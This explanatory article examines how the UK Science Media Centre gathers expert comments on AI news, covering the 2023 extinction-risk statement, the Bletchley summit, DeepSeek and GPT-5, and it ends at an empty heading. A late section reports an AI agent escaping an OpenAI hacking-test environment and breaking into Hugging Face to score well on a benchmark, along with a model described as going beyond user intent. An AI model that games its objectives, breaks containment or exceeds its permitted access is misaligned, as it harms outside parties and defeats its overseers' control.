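# The UK Science Media Centre's expert reactions to AI news

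## What is the Science Media Centre, and how does it produce an expert reaction?

The Science Media Centre (SMC) is a charity in London that supplies journalists with comments from scientists. It works as a press office, but it employs no researchers and has no findings of its own to promote. Its staff watch the news, ask academics for a few paragraphs on a story, and email the answers to science reporters at the national newspapers, broadcasters and news agencies. The SMC then posts the same comments on its website, usually under a headline that begins "expert reaction to". Many of these pages cover medicine, diet and climate change, and artificial intelligence is now a regular topic too. The Science Media Centre's *Press Officer* job advert of May 2026 lists it alongside genome editing, vaccination and climate change.

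### Origins, leadership and money

The centre was set up in response to a run of bad headlines around the turn of the century about genetically modified "Frankenstein foods", the human form of mad cow disease, and a supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism. A House of Lords committee report, *Science and Society* (2000), examined the public's loss of trust. Lethbridge (2020), an SMC press officer, recalled in a talk released as an Oxford University podcast that witnesses had told the committee the public heard plenty from campaigners and politicians but too little from people who knew the evidence. The proposed remedy was an independent body that would bring scientists and reporters together in time to meet news deadlines. The centre opened in April 2002 as a division of the Royal Institution, a science charity, and became a separate charity in 2011.

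The SMC still works from that diagnosis. Its staff look only for scientific experts. The Science Media Centre's *FAQs from journalists* explains that they expect any division in mainstream science to show in the comments, but do not seek out a scientist with the opposite view or balance from outside science. This rule is easier to apply to a vaccine than to a forecast about AI, where it is less obvious which discipline has the expertise.

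Fiona Fox has run the SMC from the start and was still its chief executive as of December 2026. She previously did press work for the Equal Opportunities Commission, a charity for single parents and the Catholic aid agency CAFOD. At the SMC, she has become a public advocate for scientists who speak to the media. According to the centre's staff page, she gave evidence to the Leveson Inquiry into press standards in 2012, campaigned to let government-funded scientists speak during election periods, and wrote *Beyond the Hype* (2022), a memoir of the centre's first twenty years.

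In *The worst form of funding except for all the others*, a Science Media Centre (SMC) blog post of 23 November 2026, Fox writes that a committee had settled the centre's funding principles before her appointment in November 2001. The SMC would seek small annual donations from government, media, research and industry, give nothing in return, and take no more than 5 per cent of its income from any one donor. Early on, Fox dropped a professional fundraiser who had been offering press briefings in exchange for money. She also asked the Wellcome Trust, a large medical research foundation, to cover all the running costs. A manager there talked her out of it, arguing that such a grant would end after a few years and leave her looking for funding again. Around 120 organisations now donate each year.

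In the year to March 2025, the SMC took in £774,832 and spent £867,876, a deficit its trustees had planned, according to the Science Media Centre's *Report and financial statements* (2025). The cap on a single donor was £40,000, which is 5 per cent of the previous year's income, rounded up slightly. Two donors, Wellcome and UK Research and Innovation (the umbrella body for the state research councils), are allowed to exceed it. The Science Media Centre's *funding* page lists both in its top band, "over £35,000", which has no upper limit, so readers cannot tell from the list how far they exceed the cap.

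The same list, updated in August 2026, includes dozens of universities, the drug companies AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline, the drinks company Diageo, Nestlé, several scientific publishers and the owner of the Daily Mail. It includes none of the big developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The funders closest to AI are the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which gives less than £5,000, and perhaps the Ellison Institute of Technology, which gives between £10,000 and £20,000. Critics have instead objected to the food and alcohol money, most recently in a study that Fox was answering in the post.

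### Breaking news, embargoed papers and briefings

A "rapid reaction", one of three things the SMC offers journalists, is a set of comments on breaking news. Recent AI examples include the SMC's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* of a new model over safety concerns, and its *expert reaction to the PHP cybersecurity issue* (2026), on flaws in a programming language used by much of the web.

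In the SMC's strict sense, a "roundup" concerns new research. Journals and universities send papers to reporters under embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set time, typically 24 hours later, according to Lethbridge. The SMC also sees the papers and asks researchers who had no part in the work to read them and comment before the embargo lifts. For instance, in the SMC's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, which concerned a paper in *Science* on medical reasoning, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey compared the press release with the paper. According to the release, the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. Carneiro pointed out that the task in the study was to suggest possible diagnoses as a blinded second opinion, with no patient to manage in real time.

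The difference matters a good deal for AI because so much AI news comes without a paper. A researcher commenting on an embargoed study has a day to read its methods, while one commenting on a product launch or a one-sentence public statement has only what is public that morning. In practice, the website uses "roundup" for both kinds of reaction. It files the PHP reaction under "roundups for journalists" and gives both kinds of page the same style of headline, so only the introductory line shows which kind a reader is looking at.

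Press briefings are live, on-the-record events, now held mostly on Zoom. At news briefings, scientists present their own new results, and at background briefings, a panel answers questions on a topic that has been in the news for a while. An average of 14 journalists from national outlets attended each press briefing in 2024–25. The Science Media Centre's *Policy on which journalists can attend SMC press conferences* (2026) reserves briefings mainly for specialist science, health, environment and technology reporters who have registered on its press lists, and excludes non-journalists.

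In 2024–25 the SMC ran 51 briefings and sent out 332 roundups and rapid reactions. Its press team of about six people therefore sent out more than one set of comments per working day on average.

### From the story to the email

Staff first choose a story. They look for science that is already in the headlines, controversial or politicised issues, new studies that the press may overplay, and matters on which scientists want to present a united view. Lethbridge called the centre "very media led". It took up the new coronavirus in January 2020, when the virus made headlines. She added that it tends to leave good news, dinosaurs and SpaceX to the many other press offices that cover them. The selection therefore leans towards alarming or disputed stories. An AI development that no newspaper has noticed will seldom get a page, even if it later proves important.

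The SMC then looks for experts in its database of about 3,500 people, most of them university academics. They must work for respected institutions, publish in peer-reviewed journals and have a good record in their field, and the SMC also selects them for being willing and able to deal with the media. In a leaflet for researchers who join, the SMC warns that a story is usually big for only a day and that a call may come outside office hours, and tells them they are free to say no.

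The SMC also gets quotes through press officers, the staff at universities and institutes who deal with journalists. When news breaks, it usually emails a large group of them for quotes, and on its *for press officers* page it urges them not to wait for the email if they have someone suitable. SMC staff often contact researchers directly as well, because time is short. They generally turn down comments from spokespeople and heads of policy. A researcher new to the SMC joins its database only after at least one quote or interview has gone well.

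The people quoted on a finished page are those whom the SMC or a press officer thought of, who were free that day, and who wanted to comment. The pages do not record who was asked but did not comment. Ten comments that agree are therefore weaker evidence of opinion in a field than ten survey answers would be.

When the news is a paper, the SMC asks researchers to read it and send a written comment. When news is breaking, it asks them the questions reporters are already asking the SMC. In January 2020, those were how worrying the situation was and what was known about it. Comments need not be sound bites, and Lethbridge says "quite sciencey paragraphs" are welcome. For some papers heavy in statistics, the SMC has also asked volunteer statisticians to fill in a fixed form on whether the data support the claims and where the study is weak. The form is meant more as a digest for the reporter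 than as a source of quotes.

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* collects responses to the one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 in which researchers and company heads called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Most contributors wrote continuous prose, but Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor at Gresham College, answered under headings: what the existential risk from AI is (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects), whether current technology poses one, what could prevent it, whether to worry about that or about more imminent risks, and anything else. These headings look like the SMC's own questions, which the other contributors probably received too. The fourth presents existential and imminent risks as competing for attention. Several of the other comments do the same, perhaps partly because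 of the question.

Neither the FAQs for journalists nor those for press officers give a rule on editing. The *Expert selection policy* of the sister centre in New Zealand allows changes to a comment only for clarity. It also rules out unsolicited comments, which the London centre encourages press officers to offer. Judging by its pages, the London centre edits lightly. Thomas's comment refers to "MMI vaccination" where he must have meant MMR. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a new AI program DeepSeek*, about a cheap Chinese chatbot, a researcher at Queen's University Belfast ends with a paragraph about his university being at the forefront of AI innovation, which a stricter editor would have cut.

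### Declared interests

The SMC asks experts to send a declaration of interests with their comment, listing any jobs, grants, advisory posts, memberships, close relationships or industry money that a journalist might think relevant. Under its *register of interests policy*, last reviewed in February 2025, staff ask again every time they approach an expert, though someone whose circumstances have not changed may reuse the previous declaration. Staff take the answers on trust and query one only if they think it leaves out something important. If an expert does not answer, staff ask once more but do not hold back the comment. They publish it with the label "no declaration received", which the policy distinguishes from "nothing to declare", and add the declaration if it arrives later.

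Not everyone quoted on the AI pages declared their interests. Ten people commented on the extinction-risk statement and eight sent declarations, which range from "No vested interests" to the title of a contributor's own book and a secondment to the Alan Turing Institute. For the other two, the page ends with the line "no reply to our request for DOIs [declarations of interest] was received". It doesn't name them, so readers have to compare the comments with the declarations to find that they are Thomas and the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz. The DeepSeek page ends the same way, with one declaration from three contributors. Both pages seem to predate the 2025 review. A missing reply is no sign of a hidden interest, and people who answer a press office within hours may overlook the request for a declaration. But any journalists who quoted these experts did so without knowing whether they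 had interests to declare.

### What reaches the newsroom, and what stays on the website

The SMC emails the comments to journalists on its press lists, who may copy them straight into an article, use them as background or ask for an interview. Reporters have asked to see comments as soon as they are available, so the SMC may send several emails about one story in a day. A reporter who files early may therefore have seen only some of the comments that later appear together on the SMC's website. The SMC publishes embargoed comments online once the embargo lifts, and it keeps everything it issues in a searchable archive.

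A typical page has a headline, one sentence on what the scientists are responding to, and then the comments in full, each under the contributor's name, post and institution. Contributors choose which affiliation to use. The SMC adds no summary or verdict of its own. Some comments are long. Soteris Demetriou of Imperial College London wrote five paragraphs on the PHP flaws, with a link to his own research group. A link to the paper or statement may follow the comments, with the declared interests last.

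### How often do the quotes get into the news?

The SMC's published figures count what it sends out and who turns up, but show little about what newspapers print. The SMC concedes in its annual report that its work is hard to judge by numbers, because success can mean that a weak study is reported on page eight or not reported.

The SMC offers examples instead. Lethbridge says journalists often paste in the quotes, and she showed an early case in the Mirror from January 2020. After the first coronavirus briefing, Mail Online made a fact box out of the scientists' points and reprinted it under many articles. Her most detailed case is a paper published some years earlier in *The Lancet Respiratory Medicine*, whose press release said that e-cigarettes were not helping smokers to quit. The SMC circulated scathing comments, one of which called the publication a failure of peer review. Only three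 UK articles followed. The Guardian used the word "contested" in its headline, the Mail and the Sun used the quotes, and one reporter wrote to say that the comments had persuaded them to drop the story or play it down.

These cases are decent evidence that the emails can change coverage, but they don't show how often that happens. The SMC chose the cases itself, and nobody knows how many articles the e-cigarette paper would have attracted without the SMC's help. The cases also all come from health reporting, so they can't establish a rate for AI stories.

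### The centres abroad

Similar centres operate in other countries, including Australia (since 2005), New Zealand (2008) and Germany (2015). The Science Media Centre's *Privacy Notice* describes the network as informal, with shared principles, and each centre keeps a database of experts in its own country. Their rules vary. For example, the Australian centre lets a single sponsor cover up to 10 per cent of its operating costs, twice the London centre's limit, according to its *current supporters* page. The centres also produce their own AI material. The Science Media Centre New Zealand's *artificial intelligence* page lists a question-and-answer piece from September 2026 on whether to put the brakes on AI. A page headed "expert reaction" may therefore come from the New Zealand centre, without any involvement from London.

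Ireland is a partial exception. In June 2024 the London SMC and an Irish charity, Airfield Estate, began a one-year pilot there. Its press manager, based in Dublin, reported to Fox and sent out rapid reactions and roundups but held no briefings. The DeepSeek page describes its three contributors as Irish scientists, and all of them worked at Queen's University Belfast. When the pilot ended in June 2025, the London centre planned to step back and let scientists in Ireland decide whether to set up a permanent centre, while still forwarding its own comments to Irish reporters.

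## What did experts say about extinction risk and the Bletchley summit in 2023?

### The extinction-risk statement

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement of 30 May 2023. Its full text is 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia.

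The reasons are in the press release, mostly in the words of Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director. Hendrycks pointed out that few people thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and argued that institutions to deal with AI risk should exist before anyone needs them. He said countries had cooperated against nuclear war and could do the same here. He also named risks that AI already posed, including malicious use and misinformation, and asked governments to work on these and the risk of extinction at the same time. The argument is that a danger this large justifies preparing before it is clear how AI might kill everyone. Leaving out a specific scenario probably allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about which one to fear.

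The ten researchers who answered the SMC were mostly critical. Some of them nevertheless accepted more of the statement than their tone suggests.

Two experts rejected the risk outright. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield saw no existential threat "or any evidence for one", and pointed to inaccurate and biased systems in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, called talk of superintelligent AI a "distraction technique" by big technology companies. Aitken argued that if the public fears the AI itself, it will forget to hold the companies to account while governments are drafting regulation. Aitken's technical argument, that AI systems are programs that "do what they are programmed to do", was weaker. It describes large language models poorly, because developers train them on text and do not write out their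 behaviour line by line.

The point about motives is better, and two other contributors made similar ones. Carissa Véliz of Oxford thought that some chief executives would rather discuss extinction than the erosion of democracy. Martyn Thomas found it unusual for technology leaders to ask for more regulation of their own businesses, and warned of "anti-competitive special pleading". Commercial interest could well explain why company heads signed. It explains much less well why Bengio, a university professor, and the pandemic researchers did, and Meta had a strong commercial interest in AI too.

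Véliz, Maria Liakata and Christian Schroeder de Witt did not deny the risk of extinction but put other harms first. Véliz thought people were more likely to be seriously harmed by relying on AI that is "more stupid than smart" than to face extinction from artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities). Liakata, of Queen Mary University of London, agreed that extinction risk "should indeed be discussed and mitigated", but gave the highest priority to fake content, job losses, the concentration of power in a few companies and the decline of critical thinking. Schroeder de Witt, an AI researcher at Oxford, saw incompetent or malicious users as the real threat and thought the safety debate had neglected cybersecurity.

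Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath complained instead that the statement was too vague to assess because it did not identify a scenario that would lead to the death of eight billion people. Unemployment, misinformation, digital addiction and discrimination would not, in Cristianini's view. Cristianini recalled that when senators asked Sam Altman of OpenAI twice for a worst case, Altman said only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Cristianini thought the statement itself should specify the scenario, but the press release does not specify one either.

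Tony Cohn of the University of Leeds expected AGI eventually, though not soon and probably not from language models alone. The models of 2023 made up facts and could not reliably construct complex plans. Humans still set their goals, which Cohn considered a strong safeguard, although someone could give a system a dangerous goal by accident or on purpose. Cohn still wanted planning for much more powerful systems to begin at once and compared it to planning for disease and nuclear war, a position close to what the signatories had asked for. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey thought the threat "could be real" but would have a different cause. Companies might adopt AI faster than society could adapt and cause an economic shock, or false information might overwhelm people, and neither requires a superintelligent machine. Rogoyski guessed that governments might not hold talks until there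 had been an "AI Incident", but they met at Bletchley Park five months later although no such incident had occurred.

Thomas made the most direct case for taking the risk seriously, arguing that nobody knows a compelling reason why a computer could not do whatever a human brain can. Thomas compared the risk to that from a large number of superintelligent aliens with internet access, whom it would be prudent to treat as a threat if nobody could prove that they could not find a way to eliminate humanity. This is an easy standard to meet, because such proofs are hard to find for any powerful technology. But Thomas also described the kind of route to extinction that Cristianini had asked for, in which the aliens might design a succession of deadly viruses and find a way to get them made. Thomas wrote "Nothing" under the heading about what could be done to prevent the risk.

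The tenth comment, from Oscar Mendez Maldonado of the University of Surrey, doesn't match the statement. He called the document that the experts had signed "significantly more nuanced" than the headlines, and said it warned that drug-discovery AI could help make chemical weapons and that robot navigation could guide weapons. The statement contains neither warning. The press release mentions malicious use but neither example, so Mendez Maldonado had probably mistaken a longer text on the centre's website for the statement. The Science Media Centre published the comment without a correction and linked to the statement further down the page. A reporter who used the comment would have told readers that Hinton, Bengio and the others had signed a warning about misuse, when the sentence they signed doesn't specify how AI could cause extinction.

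### The prime minister's speech and the summit

On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave a speech on AI to prepare for the summit. The same day, the government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* has 22 contributors. Most contributors who mentioned Sunak's promise of an AI safety institute welcomed it. He had also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", arguing that nobody can write sensible laws for a technology they do not yet fully understand.

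Several experts criticised this argument. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called it "overly bleak" because researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its risks. He added that lawmakers can set out society's values ahead of the technology, as Europe did with its 1995 rules on automated data processing. Cohn thought the difficulty of getting regulation right was a reason to start early. Véliz objected to treating regulation and innovation as opposites, since car safety rules had led to some important inventions.

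Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath, by contrast, found Sunak's assurance "comforting" and thought it premature to regulate for existential threats. He drew on his group's research into why language models seemed to pick up skills that nobody had trained them for. Some people feared that dangerous skills might appear in the same way. The group attributed the apparent skills to a mix of memory, linguistic ability and "in-context learning", in which a model completes a task after seeing a few examples. On this account, the models had no hidden reasoning ability, and making them bigger was unlikely to produce one. Even if that was right about the models of 2023, it did not address the risk of misuse, as Tayyar Madabushi accepted. Models have since learned to reason well, partly through new training methods.

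Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham took nearly the opposite view on the same Science Media Centre page. Wheeler wrote that the risks in the government's paper were "not over-hyped" and that governments should not wait for evidence of harm, especially with open-source models, whose use nobody can track after release. Hendrycks made the same argument. Wheeler was concerned specifically about AI-enabled biological attacks, a risk Wheeler had studied, and thought that models built for particular tasks in biology were for the moment riskier than frontier models.

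Some of the most useful comments corrected Sunak's speech on points of fact. Sunak claimed that only the developers were testing AI for safety. Wheeler replied that companies also hire outside consultants, and Mike Cook of King's College London said that public bodies, interest groups and research labs around the world test AI too. Sunak also gave detecting benefit fraud as an example of AI for social good. Wheeler responded that an algorithm in Michigan had falsely accused more than 30,000 people of fraud in two years, and that one in Australia had accused around 400,000.

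Several contributors had a stake in the paper. Liakata, who thought the reports did "a good job" of summarising the literature, declared having consulted on the frontier AI report. Tayyar Madabushi and Wheeler each mentioned that the government had drawn on their work. Stuart Armstrong's comment was largely about the progress of his own company, Aligned AI. Only seven of the 22 contributors sent a declaration of interests. Cohn's was "No CoI", although in both May and November Cohn declared a secondment to the Alan Turing Institute.

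The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit* is shorter, with eight contributors, at least some of whom wrote before the summit began. Wheeler and Alina Patelli of Aston University evidently answered a set of questions from the SMC about the summit's scope, what AI safety should look like and how to get there.

The main disagreement was over scope. Patelli approved of a narrow agenda and a guest list of 100 because they would keep the conversation productive. Wheeler also thought the focus suited a two-day meeting, but regretted that the organisers had moved from "foundation" models, a broad class of adaptable systems, to "frontier" ones. Because the frontier moves, a government that regulates only frontier models might relax its rules on a capable model once a better one appears. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects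 of data and AI, wanted commitments from industry on every kind of harm. Birtwistle argued that governments had over a decade of research on AI's impacts and did not need better evidence before regulating.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The government announced the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union had signed it. They recognised that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to identify the risks together and build policies in response. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration* has 17 contributors but 18 comments, because Rogoyski's appears twice. The second copy lacks the first's final paragraph, about free computing facilities for AI companies in Europe, so it may be an earlier version left in by mistake.

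Most of the 17 praised at least part of the declaration, and none rejected it. They most liked that so many governments had agreed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge found it "tremendously heartening" to see countries from Kenya to the USA and China share the declaration's priorities, and took it as a sign that there was more room for agreement than people tend to think. Elena Simperl of King's College London also welcomed China's involvement. Cohn thought the range of signatories made the declaration more credible.

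Their most common criticism was that the declaration lacked detail. Cohn called it "heavy on vision" and light on specifics, and Cristianini noted that it left open who would have to do what. Marc de Kamps, a colleague of Cohn's at Leeds, and Jonathan Aitken of the University of Sheffield made similar points. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was the most critical. Trager thought governments had agreed on principles without a plan for cooperating, and were continuing with voluntary regulation that was "very likely to be insufficient". Trager compared the declaration unfavourably with an executive order that President Biden had signed two days earlier, which placed legal obligations on AI developers. Rogoyski also regretted the lack of binding arrangements, and feared that AI would have advanced further by the time the new British and American safety institutes were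 well established.

The experts disagreed about what the declaration emphasised. Simperl was worried by "the continued emphasis on frontier models" when older systems were already doing harm. Cohn thought it concentrated on the distant prospect of AGI rather than more urgent problems such as deepfakes and biased training data. But Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London was glad that attention had shifted away from "science fiction inspired existential risks", and Rashik Parmar, chief executive of BCS, the professional body for IT, welcomed its focus on present-day problems such as disinformation. All four wanted more attention to present harms. The declaration covers both these harms and catastrophic risks from frontier AI, so each expert could find support for their reading in it. A reporter who quoted only one of them could have given either impression of the text.

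### From the roundup into the news

Comments by Simperl, Cohn, Parmar and Ó hÉigeartaigh soon appeared in news stories, and small differences in wording give some idea of how the comments got there.

The London business newspaper City A.M. used Simperl's comment in *‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope*. It kept the praise for the declaration's global reach and the full sentence about frontier models, but cut a later paragraph on the neglect of data, Simperl's most distinctive point. The story does not mention the SMC, and the quote may have come from elsewhere. The roundup includes two other King's academics, so the university's press office could easily have collected the comments and sent them to newspapers as well.

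The phrase "doom mongering" came from Lewis Liu, the chief executive of Eigen Technologies, who accused big technology companies of setting the summit's agenda. Liu is not in the roundup. "Slammed" fairly describes Liu's comment but overstates Simperl's, which opens with praise. It would be wrong for the roundup as a whole, where even Trager's criticism is measured. City A.M. did not claim to be summarising the SMC's page, and it also reported on civil society groups who wanted governments to put established harms first. But readers who saw only its headline would not have guessed that most of the academics on that page welcomed the declaration. ITPro's headline, *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, is much closer to what they wrote.

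Cohn's comment is the only one that can be clearly traced from the Science Media Centre to press coverage. Techopedia's *Bletchley Declaration*, a collection of reactions on a technology website, reported that Cohn "told Science Media Centre" the text was heavy on vision. The writer put this sentence first and cut Cohn's actual opening, which welcomed the declaration as a first step, as well as Cohn's criticism of its focus on AGI. The article also cut de Kamps's favourable opening remark about the safety institute. These cuts make both academics sound more negative than they were, though the writer called the summit a significant success.

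Techopedia also quotes de Kamps, Faisal, Parmar and Will Cavendish of the consultancy Arup, who are all in the roundup, without crediting the SMC for any of them. It introduces de Kamps and Cavendish almost word for word as the SMC's page does, which suggests that the writer copied from there, though press offices may have sent the same introductions to both Techopedia and the SMC.

The SMC was probably not the source of Parmar's quotes in Techopedia and ITPro. His employer, BCS, published the comment on its own website, where it begins "The Bletchley Declaration takes a more positive view" and has no quotation marks around the phrase "personalised fake news". The SMC's version begins "The declaration takes" and puts the phrase in quotation marks. Techopedia uses the BCS wording on both points, and ITPro also prints the phrase without the marks. Techopedia's quotation ends before Parmar's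 call to hold chief executives to account for how their organisations use AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also published the text as *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) on a Cambridge website on the day of the announcement. The SMC printed the name without accents and described Ó hÉigeartaigh as director of a programme. ITPro used the accents and the title "programme director", as the Cambridge page does, and did not mention the SMC. Its reporter included the part about the need for "concrete governance steps" but left out Ó hÉigeartaigh's delight at the international consensus.

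Oxford also published its academics' comments directly, through Oxford Sparks. *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) carried Mittelstadt's remarks on the afternoon of the speech, and *Leading AI nations convene for day one of the UK AI Summit* (2023) carried Trager's on the afternoon of the declaration. This makes the SMC's influence on AI coverage hard to measure. Counting matching quotes would credit the SMC with work that university press offices had done, and counting only the stories that name the SMC would miss reporters who used its emails without saying so.

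### Later summits

The SMC seems not to have issued roundups on the later summits in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), or at least none that is easy to find. The British science reporters it serves may have been less interested in summits overseas. The SMC did continue to cover British policy. In its *expert reaction to the government’s AI Opportunities Action Plan*, from January 2025, Louis Barson of the Institute of Physics welcomed the government's ambition and asked for more people with the right skills, including in physics.

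Universities continued to publish their own reactions to later summits. Just before the Seoul meeting, the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) announced a paper in *Science* by 25 leading AI scientists, who judged that governments had made too little progress since Bletchley. The Irish Examiner's *Experts warn world leaders to 'get serious' about risks of AI* reported that they thought regulation was moving too slowly for the technology. Trager and Cohn had raised concerns about missing detail when the Bletchley declaration was published, and six months later these scientists were still asking for firm commitments. The title of the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* sums up the views it collected from the university's Institute for Ethics in AI. For the New Delhi summit, Keating's *King's academics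 share priorities for global AI summit in India* (2026) gathered comments on sustainability, inclusion, skills and changing workplaces.

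## What have the roundups said about new AI models and incidents, and has it held up?

### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025. The model seemed to match leading American ones at a fraction of the price, and technology shares fell. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new AI Chatbot DeepSeek* has six contributors, one of whom also appears on the Centre's separate page of comments from Belfast.

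Luo Mai of the University of Edinburgh explained that R1 is a "mixture of experts", in which each input activates only some of the model's artificial neurons, saving computing power. He said it also works through hard questions at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 model did. Cohn added that these long chains of reasoning cost money and could reduce those savings. He wanted experiments before anyone concluded that DeepSeek was cheaper to run than its rivals.

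The contributors gave reporters very different numbers on the cost of training. Lukasz Piwek of the University of Bath set DeepSeek's $6 million against "the tens of billions spent by U.S. firms", which compares the cost of one model with the spending of whole companies. Stuart Elborn, a professor of medicine in Belfast, made a fairer comparison with some rival models, which he put at about $60 million. A newspaper could have reported that DeepSeek was ten times cheaper or several thousand times cheaper, depending on whom it quoted. Cohn warned that nobody had independently confirmed the true costs.

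They also disagreed about how open the model was. Mai called it fully open-source. Cohn called it "open-weight", a more precise term meaning that anyone can download and run the trained model, and noted that DeepSeek had not released the training data. Elborn also noted this, but seems to have mistaken the MIT licence, a standard software licence, for an agreement with the university. Harin Sellahewa of the University of Buckingham was more concerned about privacy, since DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where British data protection law might not cover it.

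Piwek called the release "a major disruption". Neil Lawrence of the University of Cambridge thought the innovations "relatively incremental" and expected bigger surprises from other newcomers. Lawrence's view of DeepSeek has held up better. When the company released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that it was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. It had stayed close to the American companies but not overtaken them. Lawrence's other expectation, that the next breakthrough would come from outside the established companies, has not come true so far.

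### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a livestream and a post. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called the model "a significant leap in intelligence" over its predecessors. The five contributors to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI’s announcement of ChatGPT-5* saw a smaller advance. Edoardo Ponti of the University of Edinburgh found most of the improvements "compelling but far from the dramatic leaps" of some earlier releases, and noted flawed charts and a demonstration in which the model made something up. Junade Ali of the Institution of Engineering and Technology thought the main change was that users no longer had to choose between models.

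Cohn said he had not used GPT-5, because OpenAI was still rolling it out. In January, he had run a few experiments on DeepSeek and found it weaker than o1 at some kinds of spatial reasoning. He judged GPT-5 only by the livestream, which left him "underwhelmed", and by early reports, which suggested that it was "not a real step change". He added that it was certainly no bigger an advance than that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This is an odd comparison, since Jeff Dalton of Edinburgh, on the same page, treated that earlier advance as the large one.

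Cohn's arguments were stronger when they didn't depend on access. Language models produce likely text, so he found it hard to imagine they would ever stop "hallucinating" (stating false things with confidence). He also looked up scores on ARC-AGI-2, a public test of abstract puzzles. A rival model, Grok-4, scored only 15.9 per cent, and GPT-5 scored lower.

Dalton was more enthusiastic and gave figures. His comment covers the same material twice, first in answers to questions and then under the heading "My take". Under "My take", he writes that "OpenAI's numbers show" hallucinations falling from over 20 per cent to under 5 per cent. In the answers, he gives the same figures as "the error rate" in "everyday chat", without attributing them to OpenAI. A reporter who copied the answers would have presented the company's own test results as an independent finding.

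OpenAI's post gives a smaller improvement for ordinary use. With web search on, the standard version of GPT-5 was about 45 per cent less likely than GPT-4o, an earlier model, to make a factual error. If GPT-4o made errors in one answer in five, GPT-5 would make them in about one in nine, compared with Dalton's one in twenty. Dalton's figure probably describes the slower "thinking" mode, which handles only some questions. He also reported that wrong answers to the hardest medical questions had fallen from about ten in a hundred to fewer than two. OpenAI's post gives GPT-5 a score of 46.2 per cent on HealthBench Hard, a difficult health test marked against doctors' criteria. Both figures can be true, because a model can avoid false statements and still leave out much that a doctor would want to see. But people who read only Dalton's comment would expect nearly perfect medical advice.

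Mike Cook complained that the presentation was "based mostly on vibes", with no real evidence beyond a few benchmark charts. That may be a fair description of the livestream, but the written post has many more results and describes 5,000 hours of safety testing with partners that included British and American government institutes. Most of the numbers were still OpenAI's own, so Cook was right to want better evidence. Cook also gave a "professional opinion" that AGI "as we understand it is not possible", but offered no argument for it. Cohn thought it possible in principle. Nothing in the launch could settle the question, and a reporter had no reason to prefer either researcher's answer.

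### The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

In July 2026, an AI agent (a system that can take actions such as running code) escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. It then broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the agent was trying to do well on a cybersecurity benchmark and that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

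Several of the six contributors to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* objected to the idea that the AI had gone "rogue". Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London called the behaviour "specification gaming", in which a system scores well on the measure it is given in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers had documented this for years. Gkoutzis thought the real story was OpenAI's failure to contain its own test, and that the company's warning about the model's hacking skills also served as an advertisement. Daniel Card of BCS said there was too little technical detail to draw firm conclusions.

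Oliver Buckley of Loughborough University also dismissed the science-fiction reading, but he still thought developers should rely more on containment than on the model following instructions, because the agent had treated the internet as one more obstacle between it and its goal. IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026) reports a similar view from the UN-backed scientific panel, which used the incident to raise concerns about oversight and a potential loss of control. The panel sounded more alarmed than Buckley, but both thought existing safeguards were too weak.

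Andrew Soltan of the University of Oxford said the break-in "only happened" because the testers had turned off the model's safety guardrails. This was too confident. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which describes that model as "overly persistent" and liable to go beyond what the user intended. Removing the guardrails may have made the behaviour worse, but models can overstep even with guardrails in place.

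Soltan was more worried about openly released models, because anyone can strip out their safety features. But Ali's comment on the same page describes such models helping the victim. Ali said Hugging Face tried to use American AI tools to defend itself, but their safety rules got in the way, so it turned to open Chinese models instead.

### OpenAI's halted release, and whether to slow down

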